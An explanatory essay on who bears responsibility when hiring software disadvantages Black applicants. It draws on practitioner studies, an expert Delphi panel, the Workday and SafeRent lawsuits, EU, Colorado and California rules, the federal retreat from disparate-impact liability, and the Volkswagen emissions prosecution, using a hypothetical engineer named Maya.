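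In case studies of companies developing AI, Vakkuri and colleagues (2019) reported that the people building it thought ethics was important in principle but had few means of applying it to their own work. Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, who accepted some responsibility but thought it was limited. In their view, more powerful bodies set the terms before they started, users took over when they had finished, and the systems might develop in ways nobody controlled. This fits Maya's position quite well, since managers chose the goal and the firm chose the cut-off, but it leaves out the distance input, which she chose herself.

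For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who built AI at companies, at universities or on open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI can do harm, but they almost always thought that dealing with that harm was someone else's job, usually that of someone outside their own team.

Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modular work, in which engineers build a large system from self-contained parts and can use each part without knowing how it works inside. Large programs can't be written any other way, but the same habit lets engineers treat everything outside their own part as somebody else's concern, including the people the finished system will affect.

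One interviewee had built machine translation demonstrations from existing components and published them for others to use. He knew that translations can be biased, but he did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project. He also doubted that anyone would check his output for bias, because people wanted the demonstrations to show performance figures. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and he thought the client who put a service into use was ultimately responsible.

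If the next engineer follows the same reasonable-sounding steps, no engineer checks for bias, and the whole task falls to a client who may know less about translation software than anyone else involved. The first engineer could not plead ignorance, and he could easily have written in the documentation that he had not tested for bias.

People whose work was further from any particular use were especially likely to call it neutral. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels, and said he didn't know how to prevent the harm "because I didn't make the gun". That is a fair defence for Lena, whose distance calculator has thousands of harmless uses, but it would be a poor one for somebody who sells a component designed to rank job applicants.

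Another interviewee led a technical team that made virtual-reality software for defence clients. He was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. His company was changing its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations altogether. This specialisation saves time, but someone who welcomes being kept uninformed has less of an excuse for not knowing.

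Widder and Nafus did not think the translation engineer was trying to excuse himself, since he spoke as if he were stating facts. They also criticize ethics checklists that assume an engineer can see and control the whole system. They would rather engineers answer for what they can see from their own position and build closer relations with the people before and after them in the chain. Maya could do this without foreseeing every use of the tool, for example by asking the logistics firm how it intends to use the scores and telling it which comparisons she has not made.

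Engineers who accept responsibility may still have little power to act on it. In 2023, Widder and colleagues published a survey of 115 software engineers and interviews with 21 about ethical concerns the engineers had identified themselves. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what the engineers did, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Olson and colleagues describe the participants as ethics advocates, so the results show what happens to engineers who try to object but provide little evidence of how many try.

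### What has changed since 2019

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, including designers and managers as well as engineers. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which sells AI, but their conclusions are unfavorable to the industry.

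In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many practitioners had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work until the researchers brought it up. Some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Practitioners in later studies were more often aware of such issues and could explain why they mattered, even if dealing with them was not part of their job. Some of the best evidence for this change comes from Vaast, a researcher who returned in 2023 to the same 26 people interviewed in 2020. They thought their field had come to take ethics more seriously. Surveys from different years suggest a similar change, but their respondents were different kinds of people, so the comparison is less reliable.

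Awareness also depends on where people work. Practitioners in European countries were consistently more aware than others and often cited the EU's data protection law as the reason, while those in the United States and Britain tended to learn about the subject from company policies and public debate. An engineer's government and employer therefore partly determine whether she has heard of a danger. If her employer has never mentioned it, she has a somewhat better excuse, though not a complete one, because the news has covered these dangers for many years.

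Practice has also changed. In the early studies, many practitioners had never done fairness testing, which Deng and colleagues define broadly as checking whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different groups. When teams did test, it was often because one employee cared about it or because of a public scandal. Some people discovered biases by accident. In one study, practitioners described instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities", with no instruction to look for bias before it caused one.

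By contrast, many practitioners in studies published after 2023 worked at companies with their own testing procedures. Some teams now consider sensitive characteristics and possible bias in the data while still deciding what a system should predict. Such a team might have questioned the use of distance from home before Maya wrote any code.

The change weakens the excuse that hardly anyone in the trade compares groups, which an engineer could offer with some truth in 2019. Today, an engineer who skips the comparison at a company that has a procedure for it is departing from normal practice and needs a good reason. It is hard to say how many companies have such a procedure. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence consists of what people told researchers. People at companies that never test may be less willing to talk, and people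 can easily claim to test for bias without doing so.

Hiring software may have improved less than the general picture suggests. A few studies looked at finance, health care and human resources, where laws on privacy or discrimination already applied. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people who knew how to do it. Suppose Maya's company has a release form with a box for "bias checked", and nobody has given her any data on applicants' race. Ticking the box would be dishonest, but the company would be more at fault than Maya, because it gave her a duty she could not fulfil and it could then show the form to customers.

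### Training and support

More than 120 of the 161 papers found that practitioners often lacked the expertise or training for this work, even when it was part of their job. For example, people who wanted to use fairness software often did not understand how disparate impact differs from equal opportunity, a measure of how often suitable candidates succeed. The difference matters because a tool can satisfy equal opportunity and still fail the four-fifths rule, and an engineer who cannot tell the two measures apart cannot explain that result to her manager.

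Other mistakes give people false confidence. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, participants who regarded sex as a sensitive characteristic tried to reduce bias by deleting or ignoring it. Maya's tool never used race, but this did not protect the applicants. In a 2023 study by Balayn and others, many practitioners ran every fairness measure their software offered without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. Someone with enough measures to choose from will often find a reassuring result. An employer that provides the software without the training is largely to blame for such errors, but an engineer should not vouch for a result she knows she doesn't understand.

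Nearly all the papers described a lack of support from employers. More than 120 of them, from the earliest to the most recent, reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than developing and releasing products. Product teams set the timetable, so the people responsible for finding bias had time to check only superficially. Managers resisted checks that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even less time for such work than large companies, which can afford specialist teams. Some practitioners burned out, and others avoided the work because different projects offered better resources.

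These are mostly employees' accounts, and employees have reasons to blame their managers. But executives have admitted to part of the problem in a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them in the United States and Europe. It found that organisations were struggling to put published guidelines on responsible AI into practice, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. The guidelines are therefore partly at fault, but so are the companies, which could write their own instructions for each stage.

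Practitioners said that legal risk was one of the more effective arguments for getting managers to pay for this work. The American government's retreat from disparate impact may therefore take this argument away from engineers, besides removing a protection for applicants. In two studies, work on explaining how AI systems reach their results also gained support once customers asked for it. The logistics firm could have made Maya's position much easier by asking for error rates by race before it bought the tool.

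For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation that became available online in June 2026, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems. They described standards that organisations seldom enforced and ethics programmes that varied from team to team. They often had to justify time spent on fairness to people concerned with deadlines and budgets, and intentions to design responsibly weakened as projects went on. Nine people cannot represent an industry, but many of them wanted binding rules, which they saw as a safeguard. An engineer who can cite a binding rule does not have to win the same argument on every project. Davis made the same case for professional codes.

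### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries about responsibility. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

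The experts rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"), how responsible seven kinds of party were for addressing each of 24 risks, including unfair discrimination. For nearly all the risks, developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) each received a median rating of 4 or 5. The experts considered people affected by AI decisions among the most vulnerable, but for most risks gave them a median responsibility rating of only 2 or 3. One expert wrote that these people lack the power to reduce the risks and that holding them responsible could add to the harm.

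None of the seven parties was an individual engineer, so the ratings don't measure how much the experts would expect of Maya. Her employer would count as a developer of specialised AI. One expert gave both kinds of developer the highest rating because they choose a system's design and default settings. This reasoning applies the argument from design choices to companies.

The overall result also needs adjusting for a case like Maya's. Many of the 24 risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, depend on the most powerful general-purpose models, so it makes sense to assign responsibility for them to the companies that build those models. Maya's company trained its tool on warehouse records, and no maker of general-purpose AI was involved. If she had built the tool on a language model, the model's maker would share responsibility for any bias in how it read the applications, but not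 for a cut-off of 60.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary of the study, explains that responsibility combined three things: an obligation to take the lead, the ability to address the risk, and a part in causing the harm. Experts gave a single rating for all three, so a high rating is not a finding of blame. A regulator could score 5 because it has the power to act, and a developer could score 5 because its product does the damage, even if neither has done anything wrong.

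Some experts disagreed with the majority about discrimination in particular. One argued that users should carry more responsibility than the developers of general-purpose AI, because nobody can make a general-purpose technology both harmless and useful. The expert compared AI to a knife, saying that if society held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, manufacturers would make only blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs. The expert also said it is impossible to trace an instance of discrimination to a particular choice of data or training.

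A "user" here is an organisation or person who relies on an AI system without changing it much, so the argument would shift responsibility to the logistics firm, not the applicants. The argument is good when an employer sets out to exclude Black applicants and uses a chatbot to do it, but much weaker when the harm is unintended. A man who stabs someone knows what he is doing, and anyone who buys a knife can see that it is sharp. The logistics firm could not see that the tool was misjudging able Black applicants until the firm had rejected a great many of them.

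The claim about tracing is too sweeping. Obermeyer and colleagues traced most of the racial gap in the hospital program to the decision to predict costs, and Maya could remove the distance input and see what happened to the scores. Tracing is harder in a large language model, but its developer doesn't need to know which training document is to blame to test whether the model treats groups differently.

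Another expert wanted users to do more, without excusing anyone else. This expert wrote that users should understand bias, check sources and review what a system produces, because the companies that supply it cannot manage everything. The expert also held cloud computing providers highly responsible, because many developers of specialised tools switch on the provider's bias detection and trust it to work. Before relying on such a detector, Maya would need to find out what it detects, because one that checked only whether race was among the inputs would find nothing wrong with her tool.

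The panel had its own leanings. Of the experts who named their type of employer, about two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations and only 4% at leading AI companies. Academics lose little by assigning responsibility to companies and governments, just as programmers lose little by assigning it to management. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI. They also describe the disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, for example about how much weight to give distant causes compared with immediate ones, and further surveys would not settle such questions.

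Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers will do enough voluntarily. A developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the cost, while other people get most of the benefit and its competitors don't slow down. Maya's manager has the same problem on a smaller scale if Maya asks for a month to collect data on race and a rival can deliver next week. Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to make companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause.

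## How courts and statutes divide responsibility

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in employment, and an employer that violates it can be liable even if its managers did not intend to discriminate. But Congress wrote Title VII for employers, employment agencies and unions, long before a supplier's software could reject applicants by itself. A lawsuit against Workday is the main test of whether the supplier can be liable too.

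### The claim against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to collect and screen applications. He says that he was qualified and that every company rejected him, once at 1:50 in the morning, 55 minutes after he applied. He took his complaint to the EEOC in 2021 (Dobson, 2026, *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook*). In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

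Workday replied that Mobley had sued the wrong party, because it only supplied software that helped its customers screen applicants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday belonged to any category of company the discrimination laws cover, or which of its practices caused a disparity. She let him try again, so he filed a longer complaint, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

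In July 2024, Lin let the main part of the case continue, and she explained why in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers hand over a job they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable as their agent, whether they use people or software to do it. Lin rejected Mobley's other argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for anyone.

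Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but does not make the agents liable themselves. Lin tested this with a hypothetical case in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew, so on Workday's reading nobody would be liable for it.

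Lin also explained that the ruling does not cover suppliers whose software takes no part in choosing whom to hire. If an employer sorts its applicants by age in a spreadsheet and rejects the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent. For the same reason, the supplier of Lena's distance calculator would not be an agent. The supplier of Maya's tool probably would be, because although the logistics firm set the cut-off, the tool determined what counted in an applicant's favour, using patterns learned from past workers.

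Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination by race and age. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Mobley may revive these claims if Workday's documents show that it intended to discriminate.

### Later rulings and the claims about race

The case has grown a great deal since then, though mostly on age. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join Mobley's age claim. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes her reply that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported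 that in July she included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought after the lawsuit began. In March 2026, according to HR Dive, she ruled that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims.

By then three more plaintiffs had joined, and they had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that California law could not apply to people who lived and had applied for jobs outside the state, but Lin rejected this argument on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Workday would therefore be liable for its own conduct in the state, whether or not its customers were liable for theirs.

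On the same day, Lin dismissed a claim that the software discriminated against Asian American applicants. The plaintiffs had added it without her permission, and the earlier claims about race concerned only Black applicants. She did not decide whether the new claim was true.

| Claim | About race? | Position after the June 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Partly | Dismissed in 2024, but evidence of intent could revive it |
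| Disparate impact on Black applicants, federal law | Yes | Continues |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants, federal law | Yes | Dismissed on procedural grounds |
| Disparate impact on applicants over 40, federal law | No | Continues, with preliminary approval for others to join |
| Disparate impact on disabled applicants, federal law | No | Continues |
| Discrimination by race, sex and age, California law | Partly | Continues |

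In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal her ruling on age claims early. She said an appeal would not help end the lawsuit sooner, since the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

### What nobody has proved

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the conduct they describe would break the law. Judge Lin thought that more than 100 rejections across many industries, some in the middle of the night, made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications.

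How surprising those rejections are depends on how often other applicants succeed. If 2% of qualified applicants got through each screening, and the results were independent, about 13 in every 100 people who applied for 100 jobs would fail every time. If 10% got through, about 3 in 100,000 would fail every time. Mobley's record also can't separate the effect of his race from that of his age or disability, since he was the same person in every application. To prove the claim about race, the plaintiffs need data on many applicants.

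In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give plaintiffs its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no right to demand that data from the customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. An applicant who suspects a racial disparity can therefore find that the supplier doesn't have the records and that employers send her back to the supplier.

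Workday calls the allegations false. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". It also says it tests them rigorously to ensure they don't harm protected groups. The first point may be a good defence if its customers' recruiters did read the applications. Looking only at qualifications would not settle a claim of disparate impact, because Maya's tool didn't look at race either.

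Workday's bias tests could settle a great deal, but the plaintiffs may not see them. The magistrate judge accepted that the testing data fell under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data and that the testing was for legal advice. It had mentioned the testing in a published fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies that use AI in hiring to put their lawyers in charge of such tests.

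A reasonable argument for this rule is that a company may decide not to test its products if it expects the results to become evidence against it. But the rule also lets a company tell the public that it tests its products while keeping the results from the people who say the products harmed them. If Maya ran her comparison for the company's lawyers, an applicant's lawyer might never see the 55% and 25% figures or the proof that she had raised the alarm.

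### A landlord's score and a police force's camera

Another supplier, the tenant-screening company SafeRent, settled before trial. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 and planned to pay much of the rent with a government housing voucher. The building's managers rejected her because of a low SafeRent score. She and other applicants sued, saying that the score counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. SafeRent, like Workday, argued that it did not make the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the claim against SafeRent for racial disparate impact under housing law to continue.

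SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent body has validated the score. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and a settlement does not bind other courts. Still, the settlement rightly required SafeRent to make the change, since no landlord could have altered the formula.

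In Britain, a court put the duty to check for bias on the organisation using the software. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned faces in crowds in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that the force had broken its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how its policies might affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never tried to find out, through its own tests or anyone else's, whether the software was biased. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of its training data. The judges found the refusal understandable but held that the police still had to meet their duty, which they could not delegate.

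The court ruled that the police force broke the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. This is close to the argument about culpable ignorance, but the duty applies to organisations, and only to public ones, so a private firm such as Maya's customer does not have it. The ruling gives suppliers a commercial reason to test for bias, because a police force that has to check for it should prefer a product whose maker will share the results.

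### Duties before any harm occurs

Three newer sets of rules tell developers and deployers what to do before anyone sues, and each divides the work differently.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. It places most duties on the "provider", roughly the developer, which must examine its training data for possible bias, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. In narrow circumstances the provider may process data on race to detect and correct bias, which would solve one of Maya's problems. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and monitor the system's performance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

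Colorado's AI law, also from 2024, originally required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to tell their customers about the system's limits and how they had tested it for bias. Deployers had to assess the system every year and let people appeal unfavourable decisions. After industry objected, legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 and debated rewriting it. The original text therefore shows one way to divide responsibility, but may not describe what a company in Colorado must do now.

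California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, mostly apply existing discrimination law to automated tools. They treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, much as Lin did, and require employers to keep records from automated tools for four years. They do not require bias testing, but a court may consider whether a company tested, how well, and what it did about the results.

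| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Check data for bias, document the system, allow for human oversight | Follow instructions, supervise, monitor |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Take reasonable care, disclose limits and tests | Take reasonable care, assess every year, offer appeals |
| California's regulations | Can be liable as the employer's agent | Liable for discrimination, must keep records |

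Under the European rules, Maya's company would have to look for the effect of the distance input before selling the tool. Under Colorado's original law, it would also have to tell the logistics firm what it had found. In California, the company could legally skip the test, but doing so would count against it in court. If it ran the test and wanted to cite the results in its defense, it would probably have to disclose them.

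None of these rules gives Maya a legal duty of her own. They would affect her through her employer, which might finally give her the data and the time. That depends on enforcement, which can be weak. New York City has required annual bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, but state auditors called its enforcement ineffective in December 2025. The city began to issue real fines only in 2026, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026).

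### The federal retreat from disparate impact

All the surviving federal race claims against Workday depend on disparate impact, which the federal government now opposes. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, set out to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew parts of its own rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, set out the legal argument on employment in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

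The memorandum starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Almost every hiring rule affects some racial group more than another. If an employer can be liable for unequal numbers alone, its safest course is to adjust its decisions until the numbers look right, which means deciding by race. The government may not discriminate by race, so it may not pressure employers to do so either.

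The memorandum's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination. The memorandum also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting case in which the Supreme Court held that part of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

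The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate-impact claims as a way to expose hidden intent, but with three limits. An employer would need to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that ordinary selection methods are related to the job. Applicants would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity. They would also have to identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well.

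These limits could decide a case like Maya's. Suppose that removing the distance input from her tool would raise the selection rate for Black applicants from 30% to 42% but lower the share of recruits who stay a year from 80% to 79%. Under the guidelines criticized in the memorandum, the firm would have to validate the tool by producing evidence that its scores are related to the job. Under the memorandum, the firm could probably justify the tool just by saying that long commutes make people quit. The applicants' alternative would then fail because its retention rate was one percentage point lower.

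The older precedents and the text of the statute support defenders of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Although the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". In 1991, after a decision that had made such cases harder to win, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made employers prove that a challenged practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", which in the ordinary sense of "necessity" requires more than convenience.

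The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was good reason to suspect intent in *Griggs*. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. American courts have also sometimes read "necessity" to mean usefulness, as the Supreme Court did in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819).

The memorandum's answer on *Griggs* is historically sound, but the Court did not rest its decision on a suspicion of intent. The answer on necessity is weaker still, since Congress had just rejected a ruling that favoured employers. The memorandum's best argument is about incentives. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, it warned that without safeguards they could lead to racial quotas. That warning supports safeguards, but it doesn't show that the law must be about intent.

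According to the memorandum, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Suppose Maya removes the distance input to improve accuracy, because it causes able applicants to be misjudged. That reason has nothing to do with race. But if she writes in the change log that she removed it "to get more Black applicants through", the same edit could become evidence against her employer. A cautious company lawyer might tell her to leave the input alone, or never to run the comparison that revealed the problem.

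Private applicants can sue despite the memorandum. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC withdrew two old documents on 30 June, and that former leaders of the agency called the memorandum a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking its tools because of the memorandum would have no protection if an applicant sued and the judge followed *Griggs*. The civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC told employers in August that they must keep addressing practices that cause unjustified disparities.

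States can also enforce their own laws. Mills reports that in September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance declaring that disparate-impact liability remains valid under both state and federal law. The California claims against Workday could therefore survive even if the Supreme Court adopted the memorandum's reading of Title VII. A developer that sells nationwide can't design a tool only for the most lenient state, so the stricter states may determine how much testing its engineers do.

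### Whether discrimination law reaches the engineer

Mobley did not sue any of Workday's engineers, and under Title VII he would almost certainly have lost if he had. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that even supervisors who discriminate are not personally liable. Title VII exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers, and the court thought it inconceivable that Congress would protect small companies from liability but not individual employees. It also thought personal liability unnecessary, because a company that has to pay damages for an employee's discrimination will soon stop it.

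Workday invoked *Miller* in its own defense. Lin replied that a large company is not an individual with limited resources, and that Workday's customers did not control it the way an employer controls its staff. Her reasoning makes the developer liable but does not extend to its engineers. This is sensible when the company chose the goal and kept the profit. It works less well when an engineer hid a problem from the company, since the company cannot correct what it does not know about.

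Other American laws leave a little more room for suing individual engineers. Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, bans racial discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, and several courts have allowed claims against individuals under it. But it requires intent, so it would cover an engineer who chose an input in order to exclude Black applicants and not one who was careless. California forbids "any person" to aid and abet discrimination at work. Lin dismissed an early version of that claim against Workday because Mobley had not named an employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of it. An applicant suing Maya under the California law would have to prove that she knew of the discrimination, and California courts have been reluctant to hold individual employees liable for decisions made on a company's behalf.

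British law goes further, because under the Equality Act 2010 an employee who discriminates in the course of work can be personally liable alongside the employer. The employee has a defence if the employer said the act was lawful and it was reasonable to believe this. This defence fits an engineer whose manager tells her the legal department has approved a tool. It would help her less if she had seen figures showing a racial disparity and knew that the legal department had not.

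### Why there is no software malpractice

Patients can sue doctors for malpractice, which is negligence judged by the standards of a profession. American courts have mostly refused to recognise an equivalent for programmers. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a customer whose new computer system did not work asked a federal court in New Jersey to accept a claim of "computer malpractice". The court declined, reasoning that work does not carry greater liability merely because it is technically complex and important to business.

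Later courts have had further reasons, including that programmers need no licence and have no settled body of practice that a judge could hold them to. Software contracts usually limit what the customer can claim. Someone outside the contract, such as a rejected job applicant, faces another obstacle, because American courts seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. A lost job offer is usually that kind of loss.

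Bryan Choi thinks courts are wrong not to treat software development as a profession. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he summarises his earlier proposal that the law should treat an occupation as a profession if it meets three conditions: the work requires judgement on which experts legitimately differ, bad judgement carries a high risk of harm, and society depends on the service. He argues that software development meets all three. He does not require a licence, so courts could adopt his proposal without waiting for a licensing board.

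Treating engineers as professionals would protect them in one respect. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case, it decides only whether the defendant departed from the field's customary practice. Choi wants this deference to custom because the experts often disagree and a jury is badly placed to choose between them.

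The difference could decide a case about racial harm. If Maya had released her tool in 2019, when many practitioners had never tested for fairness, she would probably have won under the customary standard by showing that she followed custom. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury could have decided that the custom was bad. Now that more companies have testing procedures, the customary standard would demand more of her, though it would still tend to lag behind what the best engineers know.

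Choi treats AI differently from other software. He argues that society does not yet depend on AI as it does on ordinary software, so it would lose less if liability made companies more cautious. He also expects modern methods to make it easier for experts to agree on standards. These reasons do not quite match Sharma's description of him as doubting the field's maturity. For now, Choi favours strict liability, under which whoever is responsible for an AI system pays for the harm it causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. Later, courts could apply ordinary negligence wherever experts have agreed on a baseline, and malpractice wherever the work still calls for judgement.

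Strict liability for hiring software remains defensible on Choi's own terms, although his claim that society does not depend on AI has quickly become less convincing. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, but common use doesn't make the tools essential, since employers hired people before they existed. If courts applied strict liability to an engineer personally, it would be much harsher than for a company, because she can't raise her prices or buy insurance for every model she works on. Choi writes about the people who build AI models, but job applicants would normally pursue the employers, who have the money.

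Choi also notes that these people often reuse others' choices. Most of their own discretion comes early, when they pick the learning method and its settings and prepare the data. Maya's use of distance from home is that kind of choice, so a court asking what a competent engineer would have done would have a specific decision to examine.

### When an engineer went to prison

Engineers who commit fraud, however, can be sent to prison. James Liang worked on Volkswagen's diesel engines for the American market. When he and his colleagues realised that the engine could not meet both the emissions rules and the company's other requirements, they designed software to detect and cheat the official tests. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the government and customers and to break clean-air law. Although he had cooperated with investigators, a judge in Detroit sentenced him in August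 2017 to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Oliver Schmidt, a more senior employee, was sentenced to seven years.

Liang's lawyers said he was not the mastermind and had acted out of misplaced loyalty to his employer. That may have been true, but he still went to prison. Although Volkswagen also pleaded guilty and paid billions of dollars, punishing the company did not excuse the engineer. The case shows that engineers can be held legally responsible even when they follow instructions or work in a large team.

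Liang's case is a poor model for most racial harm. The emissions rules set a numerical limit, the software existed to deceive the people who enforced it, and Liang knew this. Maya faced no legal limit on false positive rates and did not know about the gap. Her case would begin to resemble his if she found the gap and then altered the test data to show a customer or regulator equal results. The resemblance would be very close if an engineer wrote code to detect a bias audit and produce equal results only during the audit.

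### Paying without fault, and fault without paying

Most of what an engineer might do wrong falls between an honest mistake and fraud. Fraud can send an engineer to prison, but American law rarely reaches the conduct in between. If Maya kept quiet about a bad test result, she would be to blame, but Title VII does not apply to her, Section 1981 requires intent, and the applicants would probably have no malpractice claim.

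The law's reasons for not holding a programmer liable don't depend on her innocence, so a judge can accept them and still think she behaved badly. The court in *Miller* considered who could afford to pay and who was best placed to prevent a repetition. Damages are meant to compensate people, and a programmer's savings would provide little when divided among thousands of applicants. The threat of financial ruin might also lead her to avoid working on hiring software, or to avoid writing down what she found.

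A company may also have to pay when no one was at fault. Under strict liability, Maya's company would pay for a disparity that no test could have revealed, because it earns money from the tool and can spread the cost among its customers. Its payment would not be evidence that anyone there had been careless. SafeRent's settlement doesn't prove fault either, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

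Liability also depends on politics in a way that blame does not. If the Supreme Court adopted the June memorandum's reading of Title VII, the logistics firm might owe nothing under federal law for rejections that would have been unlawful a year earlier. The same applicants would still have lost the same jobs, and what Maya knew or neglected to find out would be the same.

Law can still change what people may fairly expect of an engineer. Once a regulation such as California's makes bias testing relevant in court, she can hardly say that nobody told her it mattered, and her manager will find it harder to dismiss as unnecessary. If the law also required her employer to examine the data, she would lose one of her stronger excuses, that she asked for records of applicants' race and the company refused.
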